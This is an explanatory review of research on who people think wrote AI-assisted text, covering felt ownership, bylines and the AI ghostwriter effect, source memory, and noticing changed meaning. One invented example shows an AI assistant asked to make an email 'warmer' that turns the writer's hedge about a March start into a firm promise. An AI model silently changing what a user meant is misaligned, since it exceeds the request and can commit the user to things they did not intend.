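# Who people think wrote their AI-assisted text: felt authorship, the AI ghostwriter effect, and noticing changed meaning

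## What does it mean to feel, claim or remember that a text is yours?

In AI-assisted writing, a person and a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, both contribute to one text. The model may supply a few ideas, finish a sentence or produce the whole document. The practice is very common. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, classified a large sample of ChatGPT messages and found that writing accounted for 40% of the work-related ones in June 2025.

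When a person and a model have both worked on a text, the question "is this yours?" can mean at least four things: whether the text feels like the person's own, whose name goes on it, where its ideas and sentences came from, and whether it still says what the person meant. The answers can differ when an AI is involved, but they nearly always agree for someone who writes alone, which is probably why people rarely distinguish the four questions in everyday talk.

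### The feeling that a text is "mine"

Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is "mine", regardless of legal ownership or the byline. The idea comes from research on workplaces, where people routinely feel that they own things that belong to their employer. In *Towards a Theory of Psychological Ownership in Organizations*, Pierce, Dirks and Kostova try to explain where this feeling comes from. Their examples include a boss who talks about "her" staff and a colleague who protests that "those ideas were mine!" The thing owned need not be a physical object. They cite an observer's report that young children believed a nursery rhyme was theirs if they had heard it first, and that nobody else could sing it without permission.

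The theory covers people's motives for feeling ownership and the routes by which the feeling arises. People want to have an effect on their surroundings, to express who they are, and to have a place where they feel at home. *The State of Psychological Ownership*, a later article by Pierce, Kostova and Dirks, keeps the same motives. For writing, the routes matter more than the motives.

The first route is control. The more a person can decide about a thing, the more it comes to feel like theirs, so Pierce and colleagues expect employees with autonomy in their jobs, or a say in decisions, to feel more ownership than employees in a centralised bureaucracy. The second route is intimate knowledge. Their example, borrowed from the philosopher Simone Weil, is a gardener who has worked in a garden for so long that it seems to belong to them. The third is investing oneself in a thing, through time,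 effort, ideas and sometimes values. Creating something is the most obvious way to do this, and probably the most powerful. It is how founders come to feel ownership of their companies, and researchers of their theories.

Someone who writes a letter unaided follows all three routes by choosing the words, knowing the text from the inside and spending an evening on it. An AI can shorten any of these routes without affecting the others. A person might keep a good deal of control by giving a model long, careful instructions, but then barely read what comes back. In a survey by Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026), *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, one respondent said of software made with AI, "I really don't understand much of the codebase", and did not consider it their own work.

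Writers' own definitions of ownership fit the theory fairly well and depend only partly on who typed the final words. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026), 17 participants said ownership grows with the human share of the work, and 14 said it depends on whether the ideas came from the user.

The workplace theory is a set of propositions for others to test, and some of the older research behind it shows only that control and ownership go together, not which produces the other. Researchers also change what the routes to ownership mean when they apply them to AI. *Vibe Interventions* (Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues, 2026) varies control and intimate knowledge separately in an experiment on AI-generated apps. Control becomes the chance to revise the app, and intimate knowledge becomes personalization, where the model receives a list of the user's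 interests. In the original theory, however, intimate knowledge is the owner's knowledge of the thing owned, such as a gardener's knowledge of a garden. Giving a model information about its user is different, and may produce the feeling of ownership in some other way.

### The name on the text

Declared authorship is who a person names as the author when they publish a text or hand it over. This declaration is usually public, and it depends on custom at least as much as on feeling. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, for example, expects an author to have contributed substantially to the work, drafted or critically revised it, approved the final version and taken responsibility for it. Under this rule, someone can be an author without writing the first draft.

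A ghostwriter writes a text that someone else publishes under their own name, without crediting the ghostwriter. Political speeches and autobiographies are often ghostwritten, as are some medical papers. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) lists reasons from earlier research, including lack of time, lack of writing skill, the selling power of a famous name, and the wish for a better scientific reputation. The client normally knows who wrote the text. The same is true of the AI ghostwriter effect, in which people name themselves and not the AI as the author of AI-generated text, even when they feel the text is not theirs. The effect is a gap between what people feel and what they declare, and does not show that they are confused about who wrote the text.

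Telling people about AI use is different from claiming authorship, because a writer can sign alone and still mention the help. Wei and colleagues also treat willingness to disclose as separate from felt ownership. One of their respondents, for example, hesitated to mention the AI but said, "Not that I'm not proud, but there is a stigma."

Copyright is a separate, legal question, and countries differ widely in how they treat AI output. When Draxler and colleagues ran their experiments, OpenAI's terms gave customers full rights over text from its GPT-3 model but required them to state that AI had generated it. A customer could therefore hold full rights over a text without having written any of it or feeling attached to it.

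### Remembering where it came from, and seeing what it says

Source memory is memory of where an idea or sentence came from. Psychologists distinguish it from item memory, which is only memory of having encountered the thing before. A writer may recognise a sentence from last week's report (item memory) but not remember whether they or the chatbot produced it (source memory). Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) apply this distinction to writing with AI in *The AI Memory Gap*. A writer makes a source error when they sincerely get the origin of a text wrong, but not when they claim a paragraph they know the AI wrote.

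Noticing changed meaning involves comparing the text, whatever its history, with the writer's intended meaning, which is what they wanted it to say, as far as they had settled that before the AI contributed. People often start writing without knowing quite what they think. If a writer had no view on some point, a model that supplies one has influenced them but hasn't altered anything they meant. Psychologists study a related failure called choice blindness, in which people don't notice that someone has swapped their own choice or answer for a different one.

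### Four ways AI enters a text

How much the writer decides, reads and remembers depends on what kind of help they get.

The model may supply *ideas*. For example, a writer asks for ways to reduce plastic waste in the ocean, gets a handful of keywords, picks some and writes the sentences. The thought behind the writer's own wording may then not be the writer's. Zindulka and colleagues study this arrangement and its reverse, where the person has the idea and a chatbot helps put it into a sentence.

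An *inline suggestion* is a word, phrase or sentence that the AI offers at the cursor while the person is writing. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) built an editor that does this for their experiment in *Who Owns the Text?*. The writer clicks a button to ask for help, and a single sentence appears in light gray after their own black text. The writer can press Tab to accept the suggestion up to the next punctuation mark, or ignore it by continuing to type. Accepted words turn black, so they look the same as the writer's own, and the writer can edit them. Other products make suggestions without being asked, so the writer doesn't decide when help arrives. In both cases, the person is still composing and judges each suggestion as it appears.

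When the AI writes a *whole draft*, the person says what they want beforehand and accepts, chooses or edits afterwards. Draxler and colleagues varied how much participants could do in an experiment with holiday postcards. In one condition participants received a finished card, in another they picked one of three, and in another they could change up to 30 words of a card that the AI had written. A person who only receives the text can only read it, and may not read it very closely.

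A *rewrite* is an AI revision of text the person has already written, anything from a grammar fix to a full redraft. The writer has already done the thinking and the first wording, but still has to check that the new version says the same thing. About two-thirds of the writing messages that Chatterji and colleagues classified asked ChatGPT to work on text the user had provided, though this category also includes critiques and translations. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) tested several rewrite instructions on student essays, including a general revision, minimal edits, grammar corrections only, and an expansion of the ideas already there. Even a request for a grammar fix, which looks quite different to a user from a request for a general revision, returns a new text in which other things may have changed.

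In practice, people mix these forms. Some participants in that research wrote the first paragraph of an essay and had the model finish it, so the opening was their own text and the rest was the model's draft.

### One sentence, four judgements

In an invented case, a writer replying to a job offer drafts the sentence "I may not be able to start before March". She asks an AI assistant to make the email sound warmer. It changes the sentence to "I look forward to starting in March", and she sends the email.

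Both sentences mention March, but they mean different things. Her draft warned that she might not be free before March. It left February possible if things went well, and it didn't promise that she would be free in March. The new sentence gives March as a definite date, so an employer who reads it will expect her then.

The email may well feel like hers, because she decided to write it, wrote the first version herself and likes the tone. She can hardly be mistaken about having that feeling, but it would be wrong to infer from it that she chose the words. She signs the email with only her name, which is correct by the ordinary customs of correspondence because she is the sender and answers for what it says. If the employer had asked applicants to declare any use of AI, that signature would be misleading.

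Suppose someone asks her, some weeks later, who wrote "I look forward to starting in March". If she replies that the assistant reworded her line, her source memory is accurate. She may still believe, wrongly, that the sentence says what her draft said, only more politely.

She could instead notice the change and later misremember who wrote the sentence. She sees immediately that a warning has become a commitment, decides that she can manage March after all, and sends the email knowing what it promises. By summer she is sure that she wrote the sentence herself. This is a source error, but she missed nothing in the text. She could also feel that the email is not really hers and still miss the change. She finds the cheerful tone alien, signs the email because the reply is due, and overlooks the promise.

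The case would be harder to judge if she had typed only "write a reply to this job offer" and had not thought about dates. The assistant would then have introduced the March start itself, and the date would not contradict anything she had written earlier.

### How researchers measure each judgement

For psychological ownership, researchers ask people to rate their feelings. Zhang and colleagues use four questions with answers from 1 to 7, of which the most direct is "How much ownership do you feel over the content of your writing?" The others ask about responsibility for the text, personal connection to it and emotional connection to it. The score is the plain average:

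ownership = (felt ownership + responsibility + personal connection + emotional connection) / 4

Averaging the four answers can hide how much they differ. Somebody who answers 2, 7, 2 and 1, and so feels fully responsible for a text that means little to them, gets the same score of 3 as somebody who answers 3 to everything. Draxler and colleagues use a different measure, and its scores are not interchangeable with these averages. They ask "To whom should this text belong" and give participants a slider from −50 ("me") to +50 ("AI"). The slider is simple, but participants cannot use it to report that the text belongs strongly to both, or to neither. Because the question says "should", they may answer with what they think is fair as well as what they feel.

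Declared authorship is easier to observe because it is something people do. In the first postcard experiment, participants uploaded their cards to a blog-style website using a form with fields for a title, a date and an author. The author field was blank, so they could enter anyone or anything. Participants made a real, if low-stakes, choice, and the form did not mention that they could name an AI as an author.

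Testing source memory requires a delay and a record of what happened. Zindulka and colleagues had participants produce ideas and sentences, some with a chatbot and some without, and invited them back about a week later. Each participant then saw 60 sentences, 40 from their own session and 20 they had never seen. For each sentence, they said whether they had worked on it, whether the idea and the sentence had each been produced with AI, and how confident they were. The unseen sentences help identify people who claim to recognise everything, and the confidence ratings let the researchers compare how well people remember with how well they think they do. Answers are checked against the condition the participant was working in, not against a word-by-word account of who contributed what, so a participant who had the chatbot open but mostly ignored it was still working "with AI". A finer test would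 need a provenance record, a log kept during writing that shows which parts came from the person and which from the AI.

Changed meaning is the hardest of the four to measure, because researchers have to establish first that the meaning changed and then whether the writer saw it. For the change itself they need something from before the AI's contribution. An earlier draft is the best candidate. Abdulhai and colleagues take 86 student essays from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and compare the revisions that the students made with revisions that language models made of the same drafts. They convert each version into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning near one another, and look at the difference:

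shift = embedding of the revision − embedding of the draft

The length of the shift shows how far the text has moved, and comparing directions across essays shows whether they are all moving the same way. This works well across many essays but less well for a single sentence. An embedding might place the two versions of the March email close together because both are about someone starting work around March, even though one is a warning and the other a promise.

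When there is no earlier draft, researchers can ask people for their opinion beforehand and compare it with the text. They can also randomly assign people to write with or without AI and compare the positions the two groups' essays take, as Abdulhai and colleagues do with 100 people writing on whether money leads to happiness. A difference between the groups shows that access to AI shifted the essays on average, but it does not show which writers took a position they had not intended.

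None of these comparisons measures whether writers notice changed meaning. The 2021 students never saw what the models did to their essays, so they couldn't object. To test this, researchers have to show writers the altered text and ask whether it still says what they meant, preferably without hinting at where the change is.

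## What did the ghostwriter experiments find?

Draxler and colleagues found the AI ghostwriter effect in two online experiments, which they ran in July and December 2022. They posted the results in March 2023 and published a peer-reviewed version in a journal in 2024. GPT-3 generated all the AI text. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two experiments, so few participants could have had settled habits about crediting a chatbot.

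### Four postcards from New York

Thirty people completed the first experiment. Each produced four postcards to a friend as if they were visiting New York, using a different method for each. They wrote one card without AI, in 100 to 200 words. The other three started from AI text. They edited one within the 30-word limit, chose one from a set of three, and were simply given the last. The researchers had generated these texts beforehand, but the website waited three seconds after a click to make each card seem newly generated.

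The researchers also tested whether text in a person's own style would feel more like theirs. Everyone first answered 18 writing prompts and uploaded five pieces of their own writing, such as blog posts or emails. For half the participants, the researchers used this material to fine-tune GPT-3, training it further so that its output would resemble each person's writing. The other half got cards from the standard model. Both groups believed that the AI had learned their style.

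On the slider from "me" to "AI", participants mostly put the AI-made cards on the AI's side, and rated them very differently from the cards they had written themselves. The writing method accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in the ratings, after allowing for stable differences between people (partial eta squared = .67). A few people moved the slider towards the AI even for the card they had written alone, perhaps because they had borrowed phrases from the AI's cards or answered carelessly.

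Nearly all of the effect on ownership came from whether participants wrote the card themselves. Ownership ratings did not differ significantly between editing, choosing and simply getting a card, so the freedom to change 30 words did not measurably increase ownership. This is slightly at odds with the abstract, where Draxler and colleagues write that more influence over the text increased ownership. Their evidence for that is indirect. Participants felt more in control when they edited a card than when they chose or got one, and people who felt more in control also put the text closer to "me". Each extra point of control went with about a fifth of a point more ownership, both measured on 100-point sliders. This is a correlation among 30 people, but it fits with *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, in which people who wrote longer prompts felt more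 ownership of the stories.

Personalisation made no detectable difference to ownership. The fine-tuned cards resembled participants' own writing slightly more than the standard cards (.77 against .72 on a measure of textual similarity), and people rated the wording as somewhat closer to their own. But with about 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The ratings were only 2.4 times as likely if personalisation had no effect as if it had one, which is weak evidence of no effect. The researchers also had less training material per person than OpenAI recommended.

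The bylines differed considerably from the ownership ratings. In the blank author field, only six or seven of the 30 participants named the AI for each kind of AI-made card. Those who named it seem to have considered how much it had done. Everyone who credited the AI for an edited card also credited a person, as did three of the six who credited it for a chosen card. For the cards participants were simply given, six of the seven who mentioned the AI named it as the only author. The website's front page described its texts as written by humans, an AI or both, so anyone who read it had seen the idea of an AI author.

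### Signing a text that feels like someone else's

Despite these bylines, participants generally did not feel that the AI's text was their own. They knew which cards the AI had supplied and tended to say that those cards should belong to the AI. They rated how far the AI had acted as their ghostwriter on a scale from 1 to 7, and the typical rating for a card they simply received was 6.5. LMU's *Who wrote it?* (2023), the announcement from Draxler's university in Munich, accurately describes people who put their own name on a card although they had not written it and "did not feel they owned it".

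How many people showed both halves of the effect is harder to work out, because Draxler and colleagues report average ratings and total bylines, not how many people felt one thing and declared another. But their figures imply a minimum number of cards. The 30 participants made 90 cards from AI text and left the AI's name off 70 or 71 of them. If they rated most of the 90, so at least 46, on the AI's side of the slider, then at least 26 cards were both rated that way and left without the AI's name (46 + 70 − 90). Three of those might come from a participant who gave the author as "random", which is not quite the same as signing. Without those three, the minimum is still about a quarter of the AI-made cards, and the true share could be a good deal higher.

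### An AI and a ghostwriter called Sasha

The second experiment, registered in advance, compared an AI ghostwriter with a human one. The researchers gave each of 96 people two finished postcards that they could not change, and told them that an AI had written one and a ghostwriter called Sasha had written the other. Sasha was invented, and GPT-3 had written both cards. The researchers assigned the texts at random, so the label was the only systematic difference. Participants had again sent in writing samples, supposedly so that the cards could imitate their style, but this time the researchers only inserted the name each participant had given.

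The upload form had also changed from a blank field to a menu in random order: AI, GPT-3, Human, Sasha, the participant's own name or pseudonym, and "Other" with a space for typing. Of the 96 participants, 71 credited the AI for its card and 79 credited a human ghostwriter for Sasha's. (The paper's text gives the AI's share as 71.3%, but 71 of 96 is 74%.) Participants also felt that the AI's card belonged to them slightly more than Sasha's did, a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation that was only just statistically significant (p = .043).

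How people felt about who wrote a card was only weakly related to whom they credited for it. The correlation between placing a text on the AI's side of the slider and naming the AI as an author was .24, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For Sasha's card it was .26. Draxler and colleagues take the weak link as support for the ghostwriter effect, and it does suggest that bylines don't simply report felt ownership. But the correlation can be weak because some people feel that the text is the AI's and sign only their own name, which is the ghostwriter effect, or because others feel that the text is their own and credit the AI anyway, which is closer to the opposite. We can't separate these two cases using the correlation alone. Only 25 of the 96 people left the AI out of the byline, so at most 25 can have shown the effect.

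### Do people credit a human more readily than an AI?

Draxler and colleagues conclude that they do and support this with a McNemar test, but the chi-square they report, 31.92, cannot be right for these data.

A McNemar test applies when the same people make two yes-or-no decisions, here whether to credit the AI and whether to credit Sasha. It ignores everyone who treated the two alike and compares the rest:

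χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of people who credited only the AI, and c is the number who credited only Sasha. Since 79 people credited Sasha and 71 credited the AI, c is 8 more than b. The statistic shrinks as b grows, so it is largest when b is 0 and c is 8, which gives 64 / 8 = 8. One sentence in the paper suggests that the researchers may have counted any name other than the participant's own as credit for Sasha. Even then, the gap between c and b would be at most 96 − 71 = 25 people, and the statistic would be at most 25.

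The reported figure does come out if one puts the published totals into the test in place of the paired counts. The totals are 71 people who credited the AI and 25 who did not, and 79 who credited the human and 17 who did not. A common version of the test subtracts 1 from the difference as a correction, which gives:

(|71 − 17| − 1)² / (71 + 17) = 2809 / 88 = 31.92

This matches to two decimal places, so it is almost certainly what happened. But it compares the number of people who credited the AI with the number who did *not* credit Sasha. A large difference between those numbers mainly reflects that most participants credited both ghostwriters.

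Without the test, the evidence is that 79 of the 96 participants credited a human ghostwriter and 71 credited an AI. Whether that difference is significant depends on how many people credited only the AI, which can't be worked out from the totals. With the same correction, the difference passes the usual 5% threshold only if no more than two people did so, and without the correction only if no more than four did. People may well credit human ghostwriters more often, but this experiment has not established that. A difference of eight people in 96 is also too small to call "a large gap", as the researchers do. Participants' opinions about what the rules should be were close as well, with 63 thinking that crediting a human ghostwriter should be mandatory and 59 thinking so for an AI.

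The correction also affects how to explain the effect. The researchers link the gap to "algorithm exploitation", a finding from other research that people take advantage of an AI more readily than of a person. The byline totals support that idea only slightly. The small difference in felt ownership fits it a little better, since people were more inclined to treat the AI's card as their own, but that result is also fragile.

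### From 7 in 30 to 71 in 96

Among people who simply got a finished AI card, seven of 30 credited the AI in the first experiment and 71 of 96 did in the second. This is the most striking difference in the results. Draxler and colleagues point to the second experiment's menu of possible authors, which is a plausible explanation. Someone who sees an empty box marked "author" may type their own name without thinking about it, while a list that includes "AI" and "GPT-3" shows that an AI is an acceptable answer. People may even guess from a list with four labels for ghostwriters which answer the researchers are hoping for.

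The experiments also differed in other ways. Participants in the second experiment handled two cards and one method, while those in the first handled four of each. The second group also had a human ghostwriter, Sasha, for comparison, and it may seem inconsistent to credit Sasha but not the AI for a very similar postcard. ChatGPT had come out shortly before the second experiment. Attitudes may have differed too. In the first experiment, 13 of 30 people (43%) thought that marking AI-assisted text should be mandatory, compared with 59 of 96 (61%) in the second. This difference could be chance in such small samples, or using the menu could have influenced the later answers. Measuring the menu's effect would require a single experiment in which a random half of the participants get the menu and the others get a blank box.

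Postcards are also an unusual test of authorship. None of the participants had taken the trip their card described, and no friend ever received it. The researchers expected this to make people more willing to credit the AI, because they had less at stake. But it could also have made them less willing. A first-person holiday card needs a sender, so somebody pretending to be in New York may have typed their own name as the sender. With no real recipient, they also had little reason to worry about misleading anyone. People might behave quite differently with a news article or a job application, where the reader relies on the byline.

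A single rate for the AI ghostwriter effect is therefore not very useful. The effect applied to at least about a quarter of the cards in the experiment with a blank field and an imaginary holiday, and to at most 26% of participants when there was a menu, because everyone else credited the AI.

### Later studies of ownership and credit

People report low ownership with newer chatbots, as they did with GPT-3. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, felt ownership averaged 2.00 when people used plain ChatGPT and was significantly higher when they wrote by themselves. It is harder to check whether the byline findings also hold. Three later studies asked about credit or submission as well as ownership, but none repeated the postcard experiment, and on credit they asked only what people would do.

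Wasi, Islam and Islam (2024), in *LLMs as Writing Assistants*, surveyed 35 people without giving them anything to write. Asked whether they owned content that ChatGPT had made for them, 18 said no, 11 said maybe and six said yes. Asked whether they would submit AI-generated content under their own name, ten said yes and 17 said maybe. Wasi and colleagues see the ghostwriter effect in this pattern, but the totals only partly support them. The ten people who would definitely submit the content could all be among the 17 who said yes or maybe to owning it, so it is possible that none of them denied ownership. However, at least ten of the people who denied ownership said yes or maybe to submitting it.

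When Wasi and colleagues asked about ownership again, after reminding participants that their prompts had shaped the text, 28.6% said yes and 48.6% said maybe. They report exactly the same percentages for signing. The match could be a coincidence, since 35 people were choosing among only three answers, or it could be a copying error, in which case the survey has no usable figure for signing. A further question described the participant as having modified ChatGPT's text and explained how those changes reflected a human contribution, so it is less surprising that 62.9% then claimed ownership. Participants also thought they contributed less to an AI-assisted story or poem than to an ordinary assignment.

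*Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (2026) has the advantage of a real writing task. Students wrote essays with either limited or unlimited access to a language model, and those with unlimited access showed less ownership. In the limited group, 62.5% would submit the essay as their own work, 25% were unsure and 12.5% would not. These percentages would fit a group as small as eight people. The researchers discuss willingness to submit as a sign of ownership. This makes sense for a general picture of students' attitudes, but it makes it hard to tell whether anyone would submit an essay that did not feel like theirs.

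A study of programming students separates the two questions, although it concerns code, not prose. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026) gave undergraduates 30 minutes to solve three introductory problems. Of the 55 students in the analysis, 29 could use ChatGPT with GPT-4.5 and 26 could use Google with its AI features switched off. On average, the ChatGPT group considered 45% of their submitted code their own, compared with 81% in the Google group. The ChatGPT group also scored lower on a standard questionnaire about psychological ownership, at 2.92 out of 5 compared with 4.30.

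The students then imagined publishing the code and picked one of seven ways to divide the credit, from "You are the sole developer" to naming ChatGPT or Google as the sole developer. Only two of the 29 ChatGPT users claimed sole authorship, compared with half of the Google group. Another 16 ChatGPT users would have acknowledged ChatGPT or listed it as a secondary developer, and 11 would have made it at least an equal partner. So the students who felt less ownership also claimed less credit, roughly as one would expect without a ghostwriter effect. Bergh and colleagues nevertheless describe their result as in line with earlier evidence that people are reluctant to credit an AI. The result partly supports this, because some of the 16 would have thanked ChatGPT without listing it as a developer, but 27 of the 29 would have mentioned it in some form.

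The form of the question probably helped, because these students, like the participants who chose between "AI" and "Sasha", had a list of options, this time with a definition of each role. As university students, many will also have come across rules about disclosing AI use. Nobody published anything, so the study measures what students consider a fair division of credit, which may be more generous than what they would put on a real assignment.

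The group averages also combine two very different ways of working. Fifteen of the ChatGPT users pasted in the instructions or starter code and accepted ChatGPT's solution. The other 14 wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT only to check or debug it, so some of them could accurately have claimed most of the credit. At most two of the 29 students could have shown the ghostwriter effect, meaning that they took ChatGPT's solution, felt that it was not theirs, and still named themselves as the only developer.

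## When does AI-assisted text feel like the writer's own?

People usually feel less ownership of a text when they write it with AI than when they write alone, but the drop can be small or nearly total. It varies partly because "writing with AI" can mean anything from accepting a finished answer to asking for help with one sentence.

The workplace theory of ownership suggests that the difference may depend on how much a person controls the text, how well they know it, and how much of themselves they have put into it. Most of the experiments involve more than one of these factors, which are hard to separate because someone who writes a longer prompt decides more about the result, knows more of it in advance, and works harder.

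### Who makes the decisions

When people explain why AI-assisted work feels like theirs, they mostly talk about control. Wei and colleagues asked people to describe two recent AI-assisted tasks, one whose result felt like their own and one whose result did not. Of the 64 people who described at least one task, 49 described both. Respondents tended to disown work they had merely approved, and to keep a sense of ownership when they had led the process, gone back and forth with the AI, or rewritten its output. One said of a disowned task, "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge." Some felt more ownership after the AI produced something bad, because rejecting it helped them work out what they wanted.

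The survey is better evidence of how people explain the feeling than of what causes it. Wei and colleagues recruited through their professional networks, social media and university mailing lists, and about two-thirds of those who answered the question used AI many times a day. The tasks also differed, and people often disowned routine emails, lookups and formatting, which one respondent described as work they would rather not do at all. Someone who doesn't care about an email may approve the AI's draft without much thought and also feel no attachment to it, without the first causing the second.

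Experiments can assign the kind of help at random. In *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration* (Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues, 2024), 131 people each wrote three argumentative essays of at least 250 words, one alone, one with sentence suggestions from GPT-3 and one with paragraph suggestions. Researchers watched them over video calls and shared screens to check that they got no other help. On a scale from 1 to 20, participants' sense of ownership averaged about 19.4 for the unaided essay. It was 3.66 points lower with sentence suggestions and 5.65 points lower with paragraph suggestions.

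In both AI conditions, writers pressed Tab when they wanted suggestions, saw up to five, and could accept one, edit it or dismiss them all. Being able to reject suggestions therefore doesn't seem to be enough to keep a text feeling like one's own. Accepting a paragraph means accepting several decisions at once, about what to argue, in what order and in what words. It also means accepting more text, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of making fewer decisions from the effect of having more words written by the AI.

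In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, Nikhita Joshi and Daniel Vogel varied how much people told the AI beforehand. Thirty-one people produced very short stories, of 150 to 200 words, about sets of three nouns. They wrote one story themselves. For the others they wrote prompts of at least 3, 50 or 150 words, which GPT-3.5 Turbo turned into stories, and they could submit each prompt only once. Ownership, the average of four ratings from 1 to 7, rose steadily with the length of the prompt:

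- 1.80 for a story from a minimum of three words
- 3.90 for a prompt of 50 to 100 words
- 4.57 for a prompt of 150 to 200 words
- 6.29 for a story written without AI

A second experiment, with 34 new people, tested longer prompts and found no further gains. Stories produced from prompts of 200 to 250 words averaged 4.54, compared with 6.19 for unaided stories. These prompts were at least as long as the story was meant to be, so a lack of input can hardly explain the remaining gap. The gap may come from losing final control over the wording, or simply from knowing that an AI produced it. The first explanation fits the postcard experiment, in which people who felt more in control placed the text closer to themselves.

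### Knowing the text

People who don't understand what the AI has made often don't feel it is theirs. One respondent in Wei and colleagues' study did not know enough about the topic to judge the AI's output and would not call it "mine". Others felt little responsibility for maintaining or defending work they could not follow.

For *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) at the MIT Media Lab recorded electrical brain activity in 54 people in an essay-writing study. Participants who used ChatGPT felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written, according to a summary in *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool for reflecting on one's own AI use. Poor recall may not be the reason for the low ownership, because people who compose less of an essay may both remember less of it and feel less attached to it. The sample was also small once divided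 between ChatGPT users and the others. In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) suggest a more conservative reading of the findings.

One result from the everyday-tasks survey seems to conflict with the idea that knowledge matters to ownership. People were less sure that they could have done the work without AI when it felt like their own. For the task that felt like theirs, 42% said "definitely yes", compared with 63% for the task that didn't. Two respondents had long wanted to make children's books or graphic novels but could not illustrate them, and felt strongly that the AI-illustrated results were theirs.

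These people could not draw the pictures, but they knew the story and what the pictures should show, and that knowledge may be what matters for feeling ownership. Wei and colleagues suggest that such ownership may be common among people who can judge a kind of work but cannot produce it, like an art critic who cannot paint. Someone who cannot follow AI-written code is in a worse position, because they can neither write the code nor tell whether it is what they wanted.

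### Effort, love and a familiar voice

People also grow attached to things they have worked on, even if the work was unpleasant. In a follow-up study, *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, Joshi and Vogel made short prompts tedious to submit. If a prompt was under 150 words, users had to hold down the submit button for up to 60 seconds or move a slider up and down as many as 225 times. The shorter the prompt, the longer this took.

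As a result, the 29 participants wrote longer prompts: the median was 15 words with an ordinary button, 35 with the delay and 49 with the slider. Median ownership, now on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 28 to 41 and 47.5. Ownership was more closely correlated with how mentally demanding people found the task (.50) than with the prompt's length or its similarity to the story (.28 for each). Everyone used the ordinary button first, so practice may explain part of the increase.

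A second experiment makes it less likely that length alone was responsible. Thirty new participants also saw questions from an AI while they wrote, such as how the relationship between the characters influenced the story. With the delay or the slider, their median prompt was more than 150 words, but they did not feel significantly more ownership than participants in the first experiment. The comparison was small, so this is not strong evidence that the extra words made no difference. In the delay condition, the median ownership score was 59, compared with 41 in the first experiment, which may be a real increase.

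Effort cannot be the whole explanation either. Dhillon and colleagues found that ownership was considerably lower for AI-assisted essays than for unaided ones, although overall workload did not differ significantly. Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026), in *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, reached a similar conclusion about authenticity, which is related to ownership but means the sense of having been oneself while making the work. In their three studies, a total of 651 people each recalled one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI. On a scale from 1 to 7, authenticity averaged 6.1 or 6.2 for unaided work and between 5.0 and 5.3 for AI-assisted work. In the second study, the gap remained after Carson and colleagues adjusted for how much effort people thought each work had taken.

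The authenticity gap was more closely connected with love. People were less likely to say that their AI-assisted work "contains love", and this difference accounted statistically for about 55% of the gap in the second study. But Carson and colleagues could not show that love was the cause. In the third study, they asked some people to focus on the parts of their unaided work they had felt passionate about, and others to focus on the parts they had not. Neither love nor authenticity differed significantly between the groups.

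Participants also chose which works to recall, and may have picked unaided works that meant more to them. Many of the works were not texts. In the second study, 59 people chose a craft, hobby or DIY project as their unaided work, and 25 did for their AI-assisted one. The research is therefore better evidence for a general loss of self-expression than for any figure on how much people feel they own their writing.

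A text can also feel like the writer's own because it sounds like them. Respondents to the everyday-tasks survey complained that AI emails sounded nothing like them. Some who had trained a model on samples of their work said the results still felt like theirs. Zhang and colleagues tested personalisation with 176 people. Each wrote an email alone, a proposal with sentence suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", an AI introduced as a style coach. For half of the participants, GPT-4o listed five features of their style from a writing sample and generated suggestions meant to match them.

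Ownership averaged about 5.6 out of 7 for the unaided email, 4.6 for the proposal and 4.8 for the cover letter. Calling the AI a coach did not prevent the drop. Since the unaided text was always an email, the kind of document could explain some of the drop.

Zhang and colleagues report that personalisation raised ownership by 0.43 points across the AI-assisted tasks, but this figure includes the email, which everyone wrote without suggestions. Their more detailed model gives a difference of 0.10 points for the email, 0.34 for the proposal and 0.86 for the cover letter, and only the last is statistically clear. The published standard errors also match those for 528 unrelated texts rather than three texts from each of 176 people, so the overall result looks more certain than it is. Matching the writer's style probably increases ownership of a cover letter, where people have to present themselves,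 but the evidence for a general benefit is much weaker.

Zhang and colleagues also recommend that designers protect ownership by making AI suggestions short and available on request, as in their editor. Every AI-assisted task used suggestions of this kind, so the experiment cannot show whether they made a difference.

### Lower on average, but often still substantial

People can feel less ownership of a text when AI helps them write it and still feel that much of it is theirs. The experiments that find a drop compare AI-assisted writing with unaided writing, for which people report very high ownership. The surveys in which people say they still own what they steered compare different uses of AI. The table puts all the figures on a scale from 0, the lowest possible answer, to 100, the highest. The studies asked different questions, so the table is more useful for comparisons within a study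 than between studies.

| Study | Ownership when writing alone | Ownership with AI | Record of the writer's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, first experiment | 88 | 13 with a 3-word minimum; 48 with 50–100 words; 60 with 150–200 words | Length of the prompt and its similarity to the story |
| Dhillon and colleagues | 97 | 78 with sentence suggestions; 67 with paragraph suggestions | Number of edits |
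| Zhang and colleagues | 77 (email) | 60 (proposal); 63 (cover letter) | Share of the final words from accepted suggestions |

People who contributed more to the text kept a moderate or fairly strong sense of ownership, though less than when they wrote alone. The very low score is for stories in which the AI supplied nearly everything. Scores also varied between people. In the longest-prompt condition of the first story experiment, the standard deviation was 1.7 on the seven-point scale, so some writers must have felt much more ownership than average, and others much less.

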